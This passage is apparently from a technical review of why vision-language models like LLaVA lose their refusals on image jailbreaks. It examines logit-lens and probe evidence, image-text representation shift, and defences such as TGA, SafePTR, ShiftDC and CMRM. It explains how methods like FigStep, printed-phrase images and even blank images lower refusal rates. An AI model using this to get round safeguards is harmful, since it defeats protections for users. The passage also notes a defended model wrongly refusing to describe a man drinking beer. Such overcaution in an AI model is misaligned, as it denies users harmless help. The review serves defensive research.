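The tuned lens reduces this mismatch by learning a correction for each layer. For LLaVA, it would estimate the first word that a state like the one at layer 22 usually leads to. A high probability for "I" or "Sorry" at layer 22 and a low one at layer 31 would be considerably stronger evidence of a lost refusal than the present curve.

The tuned lens also has weaknesses. Barez and colleagues point out that its learned transformations may hide intermediate steps in the model's computation. It might never show "illegal", because that word seldom comes next. If researchers trained the lens on jailbreaks that LLaVA answers, it would learn to turn the middle-layer states into the openings of those answers, which could hide the refusal they were looking for. They would do better to train it on ordinary prompts, including some that the model refuses, and then apply it to jailbreaks.

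*PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, so a top rank in the middle layers might not affect the reply.

### Apologies appear late in a model that refuses

Howard and colleagues applied the raw logit lens, with the final normalisation included, to 17 saved refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, or blocks. They tracked the ranks of two tokens that the model had written: "sorry" and the first token of the clause that declines the request, such as "cannot".

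| Block | "Sorry" ranks first | First token of the declining clause ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| 22 | 14 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| Last | 17 of 17 | 15 of 17 |

In all 17 cases where the model certainly refused, "Sorry" first became the top-ranked word at block 22 or 23, about four fifths of the way through the network. This makes it more likely that harm words rather than apologies produce the early part of LLaVA's rise.

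The comparison is loose. Howard and colleagues read "sorry" at the position where the model writes it, after "I'm", while Jiang and colleagues read the last token of the prompt. A word can also gain strength for many layers before it ranks first. All 17 cases were refusals, so the result does not show how the same words behave when the model complies. Howard and colleagues say that the result does not identify a causal decision point.

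Their other measurements show that the model encodes information about a refusal before it writes one. They trained a linear probe on the last prompt token to predict whether the model would refuse, and it reached an AUROC between 0.992 and 0.996 in seven text models. The probe for Qwen2.5-7B used layer 22. The model can write "sorry" two tokens later even if the prompt's last hidden state doesn't contain that word, so a vocabulary reading can miss a refusal that a probe detects easily.

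In a separate test on harmful prompts only, they trained a probe to distinguish ten categories of harm, such as violence and planning fraud or other crimes. Its average AUROC was 0.903 at the first block and 0.937 at block 22, compared with 0.497 for a control with shuffled labels. The kind of harm was therefore readable from the first block, long before any apology ranked first. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions.

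### The same decline before refusals and harmful answers

The most direct reason for caution about the word "suppressed" comes from *reasoning models*, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sorted these models' responses to harmful prompts into eventual refusals and harmful answers. They then used the logit lens to track the ranks of "I" and "Sorry", which often open refusals, and of "Okay" and "Alright".

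In both groups, the refusal words "I" and "Sorry" lost rank in the deep layers while "Okay" and "Alright" moved to the top. At the last layer, "Okay" had a probability of 0.55 and "Alright" 0.45, yet some of these responses ended in a refusal. Refusal words can therefore fade even when the model goes on to refuse, so seeing them fade in harmful answers is not enough to show that the fading caused the model to comply.

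The result shows that a decline measured without a comparison group can't be linked to the harmful answer. It doesn't show that LLaVA's decline is harmless, because reasoning models, unlike LLaVA, start with a word like "Okay" and work out their position afterwards.

Yang and colleagues also have evidence that the first word matters. When they forced the models to begin their answers with the token "Safety", the attack success rate on a benchmark of harmful requests fell from 37.38 to 4.47 percent in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.20 to 20.13 percent in a 7-billion-parameter one. Adding a refusal direction at the first generated token had a similar effect. So a late loss of refusal words can occur in both groups and still make harmful answers more common. A claim of suppression needs both the comparison between groups, to test whether the loss differs between them, and the intervention,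 to test whether changing the first token changes the answers.

### What a test of suppression looks like

Epifantsev and colleagues came closer to such a test with two text models. They asked each hazardous question several times, grouped the questions by how often the model refused, and used a tuned lens to follow the word that actually opens most of its refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of "I" rose gradually from about layer 11, and it rose further for questions the model refused in most runs than for questions it never refused. The LLaVA work did not make this comparison.

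They then gave the model the same questions in multiple-choice form, which it almost never refused. The probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of "I" stayed near zero at every layer. They call this suppression, but the refusal never formed. A failure to refuse can therefore look quite different from the rise and fade that Jiang and colleagues describe.

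The instruction to reply with a single letter was the main cause. On questions that Llama usually refused in open form, adding this instruction lowered the probability of "I" from about 0.5 to 0.05, though the hazardous content stayed the same. An instruction to fill in a numbered list, as in FigStep, might work in a similar way by favouring "1" as the first token. This is a guess, which researchers could test in LLaVA by keeping the image and changing only the requested format.

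Finally, they disabled the ten attention heads (parallel units within a layer's attention step) that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and that of "I" rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling randomly chosen heads in the same layers changed little. This is causal evidence that the components that produce one kind of answer compete with refusal. But the effect is small, and refusal did not return in the second model, Qwen3-8B.

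Other evidence makes real late suppression plausible in principle, at least for attacks on text. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used causal tracing on text models to find the layers and tokens that contribute to a refusal. They found a pattern of earlier activity that often persisted even when attacks suppressed the refusal signal at the end. One of these attacks was GCG, which appends a computer-optimised string of tokens to the request.

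The late decline doesn't appear in all vision-language models either. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-VL-32B, similarity to the refusal direction normally peaks in the late layers on harmful inputs. The model and the measure both differ from those in the LLaVA study, so either could explain the contrast.

### Controls for the LLaVA result

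Jiang and colleagues did plot the safe and unsafe scores separately as well as the difference between them. Several other controls are missing or incomplete:

| Control | What it would help decide | In the LLaVA work |
|---|---|---|
| Compare harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmful prompts that it answers | Whether the decline is linked to harmful answers | Missing |
| Score harm words, apologies and actual refusal openings separately | Whether recognition of harm fades, or refusal does | Missing |
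| Plot the sum of the refusal logits and the norm separately | Whether the cosine falls only because other logits grow | Missing |
| Repeat the reading with a tuned lens or the refusal direction | Whether the decline depends on the raw logit lens | Missing |
| Match safe and unsafe prompts in format and expected first word | Whether the curves converge because of the kind of answer requested | Missing from the twelve-prompt curve |
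| Change the late layers, compare with random layers, and count refusals of harmful prompts | Whether the late layers prevent refusals | Only a test on harmless prompts, without layers outside 16 to 29 |

The comparison of refused and answered prompts matters most because the competing explanations predict different results. If late layers suppress refusals, the two groups should have similar safety signals in the middle layers, and the answered prompts should lose more of the signal later. If the decline comes from the measurement or from the ordinary choice of a first word, both groups should decline similarly. If the signal was too weak from the start, the groups should already differ in the middle layers.

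To form the two groups, researchers would have to use different prompts, sorted by how often the model refuses them, because the hidden state at the last input token is the same every time a given prompt is run. Chance enters only when the model picks its words. The groups would also have to be matched for topic, format and whether the harm is explicit. Otherwise the refused group would probably contain more prompts that name the harm in text, and those prompts would score higher on a list full of harm words for that reason alone.

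The closest existing substitute is Jiang and colleagues' comparison of jailbreaks with direct requests. They note that direct requests often get safer responses. Since the direct requests scored higher even in the middle layers, this best fits the third prediction, that the signal was weak from the start. But they may have scored higher because of their plainer wording, not a stronger tendency to refuse. LLaVA's measured refusal discrepancy does decline, but without the missing comparison there is no good reason to call this suppression.

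## Do image features fail to set off the layers that trigger refusal on text?

Jiang and colleagues found that the refusal signal on image jailbreaks was already weak in LLaVA's middle layers. Xu and colleagues explain this by proposing that certain layers of the language model turn harmful text into a refusal, and that these layers respond to the kind of hidden states that text produces. Visual training teaches the model to describe pictures, but they argue that a picture's hidden states remain too unlike those of an equivalent text to set off the refusal. They call this mismatch a semantic shift.

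### The same harm as a caption and as a picture

LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B avoided a toxic response to about half of the captions generated for gun pictures, but to almost none of the pictures themselves.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* that visual training often weakens the safety of the language model itself. Xu and colleagues' figures for text barely changed after visual training, so they don't show this effect for guns. Even where it happens, it can't fully explain the gap between images and captions, because the same trained model produced both results and a general loss of caution would have lowered the figure for captions too.

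The pairs differ in how explicit the harm is, as well as in format. A caption usually names the gun, while the model has to identify the gun in a picture for itself. Showing the model an image of the printed caption would help separate these two differences, because the model would receive the same words as an image instead of as text.

Describing a picture is also a doubtful test of harm. The pictures include cigarettes, and an accurate description of one hurts nobody.

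Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMAligner*, found the same gap on more serious requests. They took 972 samples from eight malicious categories of MM-SafetyBench, each with a text-only version and a version combining text and image. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash each classified at least 97 percent of the pairs as having the same intent. The table shows how often four open models refused the unsafe requests.

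| Model | Refusals, text only (%) | Refusals, text and image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.56 | 0.62 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 30.35 | 4.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.00 | 49.79 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 76.23 | 49.28 |

Harmless pictures therefore don't fully explain the gap. But images don't disable refusal completely in every vision-language model. LLaVA-1.5 loses almost all its refusals, while Qwen2.5-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision keep more than half of theirs.

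### Finding the layer where "sorry" gains most

To find the layers that trigger refusal, Xu and colleagues applied the logit lens to harmful texts that the model had refused. Their algorithm compares the token probabilities at each layer with those at the layer before, and returns the first layer at which "sorry" tokens gain the most. In an invented example, the probability of "sorry" rises from 0.01 at layer 11 to 0.20 at layer 12, and no other token gains as much. The algorithm returns layer 12 if no earlier layer met this condition.

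The refusal discrepancy shows where the signal is strongest relative to safe prompts, whereas the algorithm locates where an apology starts to grow. Growth comes before a peak, so the algorithm could return a layer well before layers 22 to 24, where Jiang and colleagues found the greatest separation, without contradicting their result.

Xu and colleagues used a prompt with an instruction to apologise. This avoids the problem of refusals that open with "I", but it makes the result harder to interpret. When "sorry" rises at some layer, the model may be classifying the text as harmful, or it may be retrieving the word it was instructed to use. One could distinguish these explanations by instructing the model to apologise in some harmless case, such as whenever a text mentions a colour, and checking whether "sorry" rises at the same layer.

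The algorithm was run only on texts that the model had refused, so it shows where an apology forms when the safeguard works. It can't show whether the same layers stay inactive on harmful texts that the model answers. If "sorry" also rose in those layers on answered texts and then faded, the layers would mark a tendency to refuse that doesn't determine whether the model refuses.

Xu and colleagues then tested the layers by masking attention, which stops a token from taking in information from other tokens at a chosen layer. They concluded that hidden states at specific layers play a crucial part in activating the safety mechanism. Because masking changes the computation, it is better evidence than the logit lens alone. But it may also stop the model from taking in the word "gun", which could prevent a refusal even if the safety mechanism still works. A useful control would mask the same attention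 on harmless captions and test whether the model can still identify what they describe.

### How different are the hidden states?

The next step in the argument compares each picture with its caption inside the model. A picture occupies hundreds of tokens and a caption perhaps a few dozen, so Xu and colleagues averaged the hidden states of each before computing the cosine similarity. With *n* image tokens *v* and *m* caption tokens *c*, the similarity at layer *l* is

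$$\mathrm{sim}^{l} = \cos\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i^{l},\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j^{l}\right)$$

They found low similarity in the layers where text triggers refusals. They infer that the picture's meaning has shifted relative to the caption's, and that this shift misleads the safety mechanism.

In Xu and colleagues' examples, ordinary vision-language models name the gun when given a picture of one, so low similarity doesn't mean that the content of the picture has been lost. At most, the content is in a form that the later layers can use for description but not for refusal. An averaged similarity can't establish even this narrower claim, because the average covers everything in the picture, including the background, the colours and the position of objects.

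Similarity scores of this kind have a more general problem. In *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Ding (2026) tested 13 vision-language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They replaced the visual tokens with random noise of the same magnitude or with tokens from an unrelated image, then used several standard scores to measure how similar the image and text hidden states were. The table gives medians across the models.

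| Measure | Correct image | Unrelated image | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on image questions (%) | 85.4 | 36.1 | 39.0 |
| Largest principal-angle cosine | 0.705 | 0.664 | 0.830 |
| CKA | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.202 |
| SVCCA | 0.496 | 0.474 | 0.579 |

The last three rows measure the similarity of two sets of hidden states in different ways, and higher values mean greater similarity. On all three, noise is more similar to the text than the correct image is, although the models can no longer answer the questions when noise replaces the image. Wang and colleagues trace this to the weights that image and text tokens share. The MLP in each layer pushes its outputs towards a few dominant directions whatever the input, so unrelated inputs can end up with similar hidden states.

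They did not test the averaged cosine that Xu and colleagues used, and their models did not include LLaVA-1.5 or 1.6. Their warning also concerns high scores, whereas Xu and colleagues rely on low ones. Still, if a similarity score can rise when the content disappears, a low score is poor evidence that content is missing. Xu and colleagues' comparison would be more informative if it included the similarity between each picture and a different picture's caption, which would show how much of the score reflects content. It would also help to measure the similarity between harmful pictures that the model refuses and their captions. If refused pictures are no closer to their captions than answered ones, the distance does not prevent refusal.

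### Adding text states to a picture

Xu and colleagues tried to show causation by adding the average of the text's hidden states to the image's hidden states, and the model refused more often. They take this as confirmation that the image fails to trigger a refusal because its hidden states are too far from those of text.

The result could have a simpler explanation. The average hidden state of a caption about a gun contains information about guns in the form that text produces, so adding it may give the text safeguard harmful text to respond to. The model would then refuse for the same reason it refuses the caption, and the experiment would reveal little about how the model handles the picture.

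Two variations of the experiment would help test Xu and colleagues' explanation. Researchers could add the states of the gun caption to a picture of a flower. If the model refused that as well, the text alone would be causing the refusals. They could also add the states of a harmless caption to a picture of a gun. If that also produced refusals, moving the picture towards text in general would be enough, as the explanation requires.

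In a cleaner experiment on a related question, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the part of the model that produces refusals still works when the input includes an image. They computed a refusal direction from refused harmful texts and harmless ones, then added it to the hidden states of 50 harmless image requests per model, at the layer where the two kinds of text differed most. For comparison, they shifted the same hidden states equally far in the opposite direction and in a perpendicular one.

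| Direction of the push | Requests refused, across the four models |
|---|---|
| Towards refused texts | 68–92% |
| Away from refused texts | 0–8% |
| At right angles | 0–18% |

The high rates in the top row are partly a result of how Zhang and colleagues chose the strength of the push. They set it at the median needed to make a separate group of 20 harmless requests fail. The comparison with the other rows is more informative. A push of equal size in another direction rarely produced a refusal, so general disruption can't account for most of the effect.

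This supports one part of Xu and colleagues' account and limits another. The later layers can still produce a refusal when the input includes an image, so the refusal mechanism isn't missing or disabled. The push changes only the last token and leaves the image tokens where they were, so refusal doesn't require the image tokens to resemble text. Refusal seems to depend on whether the last token gets far enough along the refusal direction, which almost never happens with unsafe image requests in either LLaVA model. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) complicates the idea of one shared mechanism, since it finds that safety on text is far easier to localise than safety on images.

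### Training images to resemble their captions

If distance from text is the problem, training that reduces the distance should bring refusals back. Xu and colleagues built a method to do this, Text-Guided Alignment (*TGA*). For each training image, it retrieves a related text from a large collection. The model learns to predict the image's caption, as in ordinary visual training, but the loss has an extra term that compares the hidden states of the image, the caption and the retrieved text. This term falls as the image's hidden states move closer to the caption's. The retrieved text guides the model towards the region where text on that subject lies.

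TGA involves no safety training on images, so any gain in refusals should come from safeguards the language model learned on text. The trained model avoided a toxic response to 29.42 percent of knife pictures and 30.83 percent of gun pictures. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral managed 1.95 percent on guns, so TGA closes more than half of the gap between pictures and captions there.

This is the strongest evidence Xu and colleagues offer, because changing the training changed the behaviour. After the change, the model still gave toxic responses to about 70 percent of these pictures by their own measure. The distance between image features and text may explain only part of the failure, or the training may have reduced only part of that distance.

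TGA's gain is weaker evidence for this explanation because the collection it retrieves texts from includes 5,000 toxic ones. If the model learned to associate certain pictures with toxic text in particular, it could refuse more often without representing images better in general. Training without the toxic texts would test this.

Xu and colleagues also present as a success an example in which the TGA model refuses to describe a man drinking beer. For most users this would be an error, and it suggests that the model may have become more likely to refuse certain subjects without getting better at recognising danger. The defence success rate can't distinguish between these two changes, because it counts any refusal to describe a listed subject as a success.

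Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, tested a similar idea without any curated safety data. While training the projector, they penalised the distance between every image token and every text token from the same image-caption pair:

$$L = L_{\text{caption}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n} \lVert v_a - t_b \rVert^2$$

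Here *v* and *t* are the image and text tokens as they enter the language model, *m* and *n* are the numbers of each, and α keeps the penalty from overwhelming the caption loss. In the standard LLaVA-1.5, image tokens were more than 30 times as far from text tokens as text tokens were from each other. The penalty reduced this distance and lowered the rate of unsafe responses by up to 16.3 percent across several benchmarks.

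A second method with a different loss also improved safety, which makes the general idea more credible but doesn't show that particular middle layers are responsible. Yang, Stice and colleagues applied the penalty only at the language model's input, and found that applying it to deeper layers brought no further gain in safety. Reducing the distance at the input also reduced it in later layers, so the experiment can't show which of these changes improved safety.

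They also report a correlation of 0.71 between a model's image-text distance and its rate of unsafe responses. I would give this little weight on its own, because with the five models they count, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about 18 percent of the time. Their distance measure, the modality integration rate, did not reliably distinguish real images from noise when Wang and colleagues tested it.

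Even a blank or irrelevant image can get a model to answer a harmful text prompt that it would otherwise refuse. This is a further difficulty for Xu and colleagues, because the harm is already in text form, so a picture's failure to resemble text can't be the whole explanation. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024), which starts from this observation, proposes instead that adding an image shifts the representation of the entire input away from what the language model was trained on.

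### Layers 7 and 8, well before the peak

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *SafePTR*, looked for the layers where models are most vulnerable to harmful input. They removed the hidden states of the image or text that carried the attack from a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how often the attack still worked. Removing them from two to four early-middle layers cut the attack success rate from 67.3 to 4.2 percent. The most sensitive layers were 7 and 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4, and 4 and 5 in DeepSeek-VL2. Removing the same hidden states from later layers lowered the rate much less.

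In LLaVA, this places the disturbance at layer 8, before Jiang and colleagues' range starts at layer 16 and before the separation between harmful and harmless prompts begins to peak at layer 22. The two studies used different versions of LLaVA, but both versions have 32-layer language models. If the image has already disrupted processing by layer 8, it affects the refusal signal as it forms in the middle layers. This fits a signal that is weak from the start better than one that forms normally and is then suppressed.

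But layers 7 and 8 may simply be where information from the image reaches the rest of the prompt. Without that information, the FigStep prompt would only ask the model to fill in a list, with no indication of the list's topic. The model's answer would be harmless, and the attack success rate would fall even though no safeguard had been triggered. Counting refusals separately from irrelevant answers would show whether the attack failed because of a safeguard or because the image's content was missing.

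Chen and colleagues' full defence offers some evidence against this reading. In the sensitive layers, it removes only the 10 percent of tokens that differ most from a safety instruction, and it restores features from them afterwards. With this defence, attack success on FigStep fell from 51.0 to 1.6 percent. LLaVA-1.5's score for reading text in images on MM-Vet rose slightly, from 21.9 to 23.9, so the model could evidently still read printed words in harmless images.

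The defence has a confound of its own, because the safety instruction tells the model to reply "I am sorry" if the content is harmful. Some of the refusals could come from that sentence. The results for different amounts of pruning on LLaVA-1.5 help to separate the two effects:

| Tokens removed | Attack success, FigStep (%) | Attack success, MM-SafetyBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 52.3 |
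| 2.5% | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| 5% | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The top row matches the undefended model, so it probably doesn't include the instruction. If the other rows do, the instruction and light pruning together lowered attack success on FigStep by only 11.6 points. The much larger drop between 2.5 and 5 percent pruning must then come mainly from removing more tokens.

Chen and colleagues also claim that less than 1 percent of tokens cause the unsafe behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the same numbers. They classify 0.56 percent of LLaVA's tokens on FigStep as harmful. Removing the most deviant 2.5 percent of tokens should remove most of these, yet the attack still succeeded in 39.4 percent of cases.

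Their comparison with AdaShield, a defence that adds a safety prompt, bears more directly on Xu and colleagues' explanation. AdaShield does not change the image, but it reduced attack success on FigStep from 51.0 to 13.0 percent in LLaVA-1.5. So the image's hidden states can contribute to a refusal without first becoming more like text, if the prompt asks for caution. Part of this reduction may come from the model refusing indiscriminately, since its overall score on MM-Vet fell from 30.3 to 21.6. In DeepSeek-VL2, the prompt reduced attack success only from 54.4 to 51.8 percent.

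An early disturbance doesn't rule out further losses in later layers. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) compares successful and failed jailbreaks in Qwen2-VL, whereas the LLaVA curves don't separate the two. It measures how closely the image tokens match a set of directions built from unsafe keywords. The two groups hardly differ in the shallow layers, but the match fades with depth when the jailbreak succeeds. This resembles the loss that Jiang and colleagues describe, although they examine the last input token rather than the image tokens. Image tokens may also stop carrying information about harm after later tokens have picked it up, so the model as a whole may not have lost it.

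## Does adding an image make a harmful request look safe to the model?

Xu and colleagues argue that an image's hidden states are too unlike text to trigger a refusal, but this leaves open where those states end up. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* that an image moves the hidden state of the last input token towards the region that harmless text occupies, so the model treats a harmful request as safer than it is. They call this *safety perception distortion*.

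### Pairing each picture with a caption

Zou and colleagues built pairs of inputs to isolate the effect of the image. One input in each pair contains a request and a picture, and the other replaces the picture with a caption. The model under test wrote the captions. Its prompt included the original request and the instruction "Based on the Request, describe the image."

The unsafe pairs come from 160 requests in MM-SafetyBench. The text uses only a vague phrase such as "this product", and the image conveys the harm. Each request has three versions, with a generated picture, a printed phrase, or both, which gives 480 unsafe inputs. The requests cover eight of the benchmark's 13 categories, including illegal activity and fraud. Zou and colleagues left out the other five, which include legal and financial advice, because models rarely refuse those requests even when they are written entirely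 as text.

The 160 safe requests come from LLaVA-Instruct-80k, a subset of LLaVA's training data. Zou and colleagues also made printed and combined versions of these requests, so that printed text alone would not mark an input as unsafe.

### What the probes could separate

The researchers trained linear probes on each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B to tell safe inputs from unsafe ones. They used 128 requests of each kind for training and the remaining 32 for testing. Random guessing would be 50 percent accurate.

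| Inputs used for training | Inputs used for testing | Approximate accuracy in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Request and caption | Request and caption | 90% |
| Request and image | Request and image | 65% |
| Request and caption | Request and image | 60% |

Most of the errors in the last row are unsafe inputs classified as safe. The probe trained on captions classified about 95 percent of the safe image inputs as safe, but also about 70 percent of the unsafe ones.

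The last row is evidence that adding an image shifts scores towards the safe side, but it doesn't show on its own that images remove the distinction between safe and unsafe inputs. Suppose a caption probe gives unsafe inputs a score of −2 and safe inputs a score of 2, with the threshold at 0. If an image adds 3 to every score, unsafe inputs score 1 and safe inputs score 5. The probe now classifies everything as safe, although the two groups are as far apart as before and a threshold of 3 would separate them.

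The 65 percent in the middle row is the evidence for a weaker distinction, because that probe could learn a new threshold and a new direction from the image inputs. The figure is rough because the test set contains only 64 different requests. If the three versions of a request tend to give the same result, the standard error is about 6 percentage points. Chance could easily explain the difference between 60 and 65 percent, but the difference between 65 and 90 percent is much too large to be chance.

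Each probe also had only 768 training inputs, while a hidden state in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 4,096 numbers. With so few inputs, a probe can easily memorise accidental patterns. The caption probe had the same disadvantage and still reached 90 percent, so the contrast holds. But a probe trained on more data might score above 65 percent on the image inputs.

### The geometry of the shift

Zou and colleagues define a *safety direction* at each layer using only the caption inputs. It is the average hidden state of the safe ones minus that of the unsafe ones:

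$$s^{l} = \bar{h}^{l}_{\text{safe, caption}} - \bar{h}^{l}_{\text{unsafe, caption}}$$

This is the harmfulness direction reversed, so it points from harmful to harmless. The image-induced shift is the change in the hidden state when the picture replaces its caption:

$$m^{l} = h^{l}_{\text{image}} - h^{l}_{\text{caption}}$$

The cosine similarity between *m* and *s* shows how much of the shift points towards the safe side.

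An invented example with two dimensions makes this easier to picture. Let the first number be the position along the safety direction and the second stand for everything else, such as what the picture looks like. Unsafe captions average (−2, 0) and safe captions (2, 0), so *s* = (4, 0), and the boundary between them lies at 0 on the first axis. A harmful request has the hidden state (−2, 1) with its caption and (1, 5) with its picture. The shift is (3, 4), and its length is 5:

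$$\cos(m, s) = \frac{3 \times 4 + 4 \times 0}{5 \times 4} = 0.6$$

The image has moved the request across the boundary to the safe side, and also a long way in the other dimension, which is unrelated to safety.

To link the shift with behaviour, Zou and colleagues divided the unsafe image inputs into those the model answered and those it refused. The cosine between the average shift and the safety direction was above 0.7 for the answered inputs and below 0.2 for the refused ones. The squared cosine gives the share of the shift's squared length that lies along the safety direction, so that share is about half for the answered inputs and less than 4 percent for the refused ones.

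Zou and colleagues also report a positive correlation between this cosine and the attack success rate, but it adds little evidence. The correlation is based on four groups of inputs. Two are the answered and refused inputs, whose success rates are 100 and 0 percent by definition, and a third combines those two.

The cosines describe average shifts, and averaging cancels out much of what is specific to each picture, so the cosine for an individual request could be considerably lower. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead measures the shift separately for each prompt. It also compares the text-only input with two image versions, one benign and one designed as a jailbreak, which helps separate the effect of harmful content from the effect of having any image.

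### Less harmful, or just less likely to be refused?

The safety direction may measure refusal as well as harmfulness. Zou and colleagues chose categories that the models usually refuse as text, so the unsafe captions are mostly requests that the model would refuse, and the safe captions are requests that it would answer. The difference between their averages therefore mixes the harmfulness direction with the refusal direction, which Zhao and colleagues found to be distinct in text models. A shift along the safety direction could mean that the model no longer represents the request as harmful, or that it still does but is less inclined to refuse.

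One of Zou and colleagues' own results favours the second reading. They found that AdaShield's safety prompt moves the hidden states of both safe and unsafe inputs towards the unsafe side in most layers. A warning to be careful doesn't make a harmless request harmful, so position along this direction seems to reflect caution at least as much as recognition of harm.

Harmful text requests that the model answers, and harmless ones that it refuses, would help to show whether the direction tracks harmfulness or refusal. If the harmful but answered requests lie on the safe side, the direction mainly tracks refusal.

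### A blank image can be enough

Zou and colleagues' fourth group combines unsafe requests and their captions with a blank image. The text is the same with and without the image, so the caption's wording can't explain any difference. The shift was still towards the safe side, and some of the attacks succeeded. Zou and colleagues conclude that the shift comes from the visual modality itself, not from particular content.

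*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* reports how much adding an image can affect a model's answers when the text states the harm. It tests LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLSafe, which pairs harmful text requests with harmless pictures, and on jailbreak prompts with photographs added.

| Input | Unsafe responses, VLSafe (%) | Unsafe responses, jailbreak prompts (%) |
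|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.91 | 12.73 |
| Request and caption | 5.52 | 4.85 |
| Request and blank image | 56.87 | 23.94 |
| Request and original image | 61.53 | 21.52 |

On VLSafe, adding a blank image does almost as much damage as adding a real photograph. On the jailbreak prompts, the blank image does slightly more damage than the photograph, but both do much less than on VLSafe.

Some kinds of image weaken refusals more than others. In Zou and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average attack success rate across the eight clearly harmful categories is 22 percent for questions in text alone, 18 percent with a generated picture, and 53 percent with an image of a printed phrase. If adding any image were enough to make a request look safe, generated pictures should have raised the rate too.

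The way they counted refusals may explain part of this. They searched for stock phrases, so a response such as "I cannot tell what this product is" could count as a refusal when the model had only failed to identify the picture. Even so, printed words clearly have an effect that a generated picture alone does not, and a shift common to all images can't account for this difference.

### ShiftDC gives the image input its caption's position

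To test their explanation, Zou and colleagues built a defence called *ShiftDC*, which removes the part of the shift that lies along the safety direction. The model first writes a caption for the picture. It then processes the request with the caption, and ShiftDC compares the resulting hidden states with those for the request and picture. At each chosen layer, it subtracts the projection of the shift onto the safety direction:

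$$\hat{h}^{l} = h^{l}_{\text{image}} - \frac{m^{l} \cdot s^{l}}{\lVert s^{l} \rVert^{2}}\, s^{l}$$

In the example, the projection is (12/16) × (4, 0) = (3, 0). Subtracting it moves the hidden state from (1, 5) to (−2, 5). This puts the request back on the unsafe side, while the second coordinate, which stands for visual content, stays at 5.

The first number is now −2, the same as for the caption. Under the formula, ShiftDC always gives the image input the same position along the safety direction as its caption and leaves everything else unchanged. If the caption makes the harm plainer than the picture does, that difference also affects the corrected hidden state.

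The results fit this description. The table shows attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged over the same eight categories. Zou and colleagues applied ECSO, a defence that replaces the image with a caption, to every input.

| Image | No defence (%) | Caption instead of image, ECSO (%) | ShiftDC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Printed phrase | 53 | 13 | 10 |
| Both | 53 | 19 | 10 |

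On FigStep, the rate fell from 62.4 percent to 9.7 percent with captions and 8.5 percent with ShiftDC. Captions alone therefore provide most of the gain in safety, but ShiftDC also lets the model keep using the picture. With ShiftDC, the model scored 30.4 on MM-Vet, almost the same as the original 30.5, while captions lowered the score to 25.4.

The defence looks much weaker when results are averaged over all 13 categories, with a fall from 69.3 to 39.7 percent on printed phrases. In the five categories that Zou and colleagues left out of their analysis, such as financial advice, the models answer most requests with or without an image, so ShiftDC has no refusal to restore.

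The researchers also asked each model directly whether a request was harmful. With ShiftDC, the models were about as accurate on image inputs as on text, with few additional false alarms on harmless requests. The models seem to recognize harm better with ShiftDC, but the information could again have come from the caption.

In both LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, correction worked best when it started in the middle layers and worst when it started at the first layer. Correcting only the last ten layers also worked poorly. If late suppression were the main reason for harmful answers, a late correction should have done better. This is weak evidence against that explanation, though, because starting later also corrects fewer layers.

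### CMRM removes more of the image's influence

*CMRM* (Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation), the earlier method from *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, has no safety direction. It estimates what the mere presence of an image does by comparing the request alone with the request plus a blank or noisy image. It then removes that whole effect from the real input:

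$$\hat{h}^{l} = h^{l}_{\text{image}} + \alpha\left(h^{l}_{\text{text}} - h^{l}_{\text{blank}}\right)$$

The coefficient α sets the strength, and a value of 1 generally worked well. Suppose a blank image shifts the request in the example by (2, 3). With α = 1, CMRM moves the hidden state from (1, 5) to (−1, 2). This also puts the request on the unsafe side, but it cuts the second number by more than half.

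One version of CMRM computes the difference for each request, and another uses the main direction of variation across a dataset. The per-request version lowered unsafe responses on VLSafe from 61.53 to 3.15 percent, close to the rate without an image. Because CMRM uses no caption and keeps the request the same with and without the blank image, it gives cleaner evidence than ShiftDC that an image-induced shift contributes to harmful answers, at least when the harm is in the text.

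CMRM worked best when it changed all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, but ShiftDC did worst with that setting. Zou and colleagues suggest that a meaningful safety direction is hard to extract in early layers. CMRM doesn't need such a direction, which could explain the difference.

In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) compared both methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using harmful text requests with images that combine a generated picture and printed words. In its original form, ECSO uses a caption only when the model judges its own first response unsafe.

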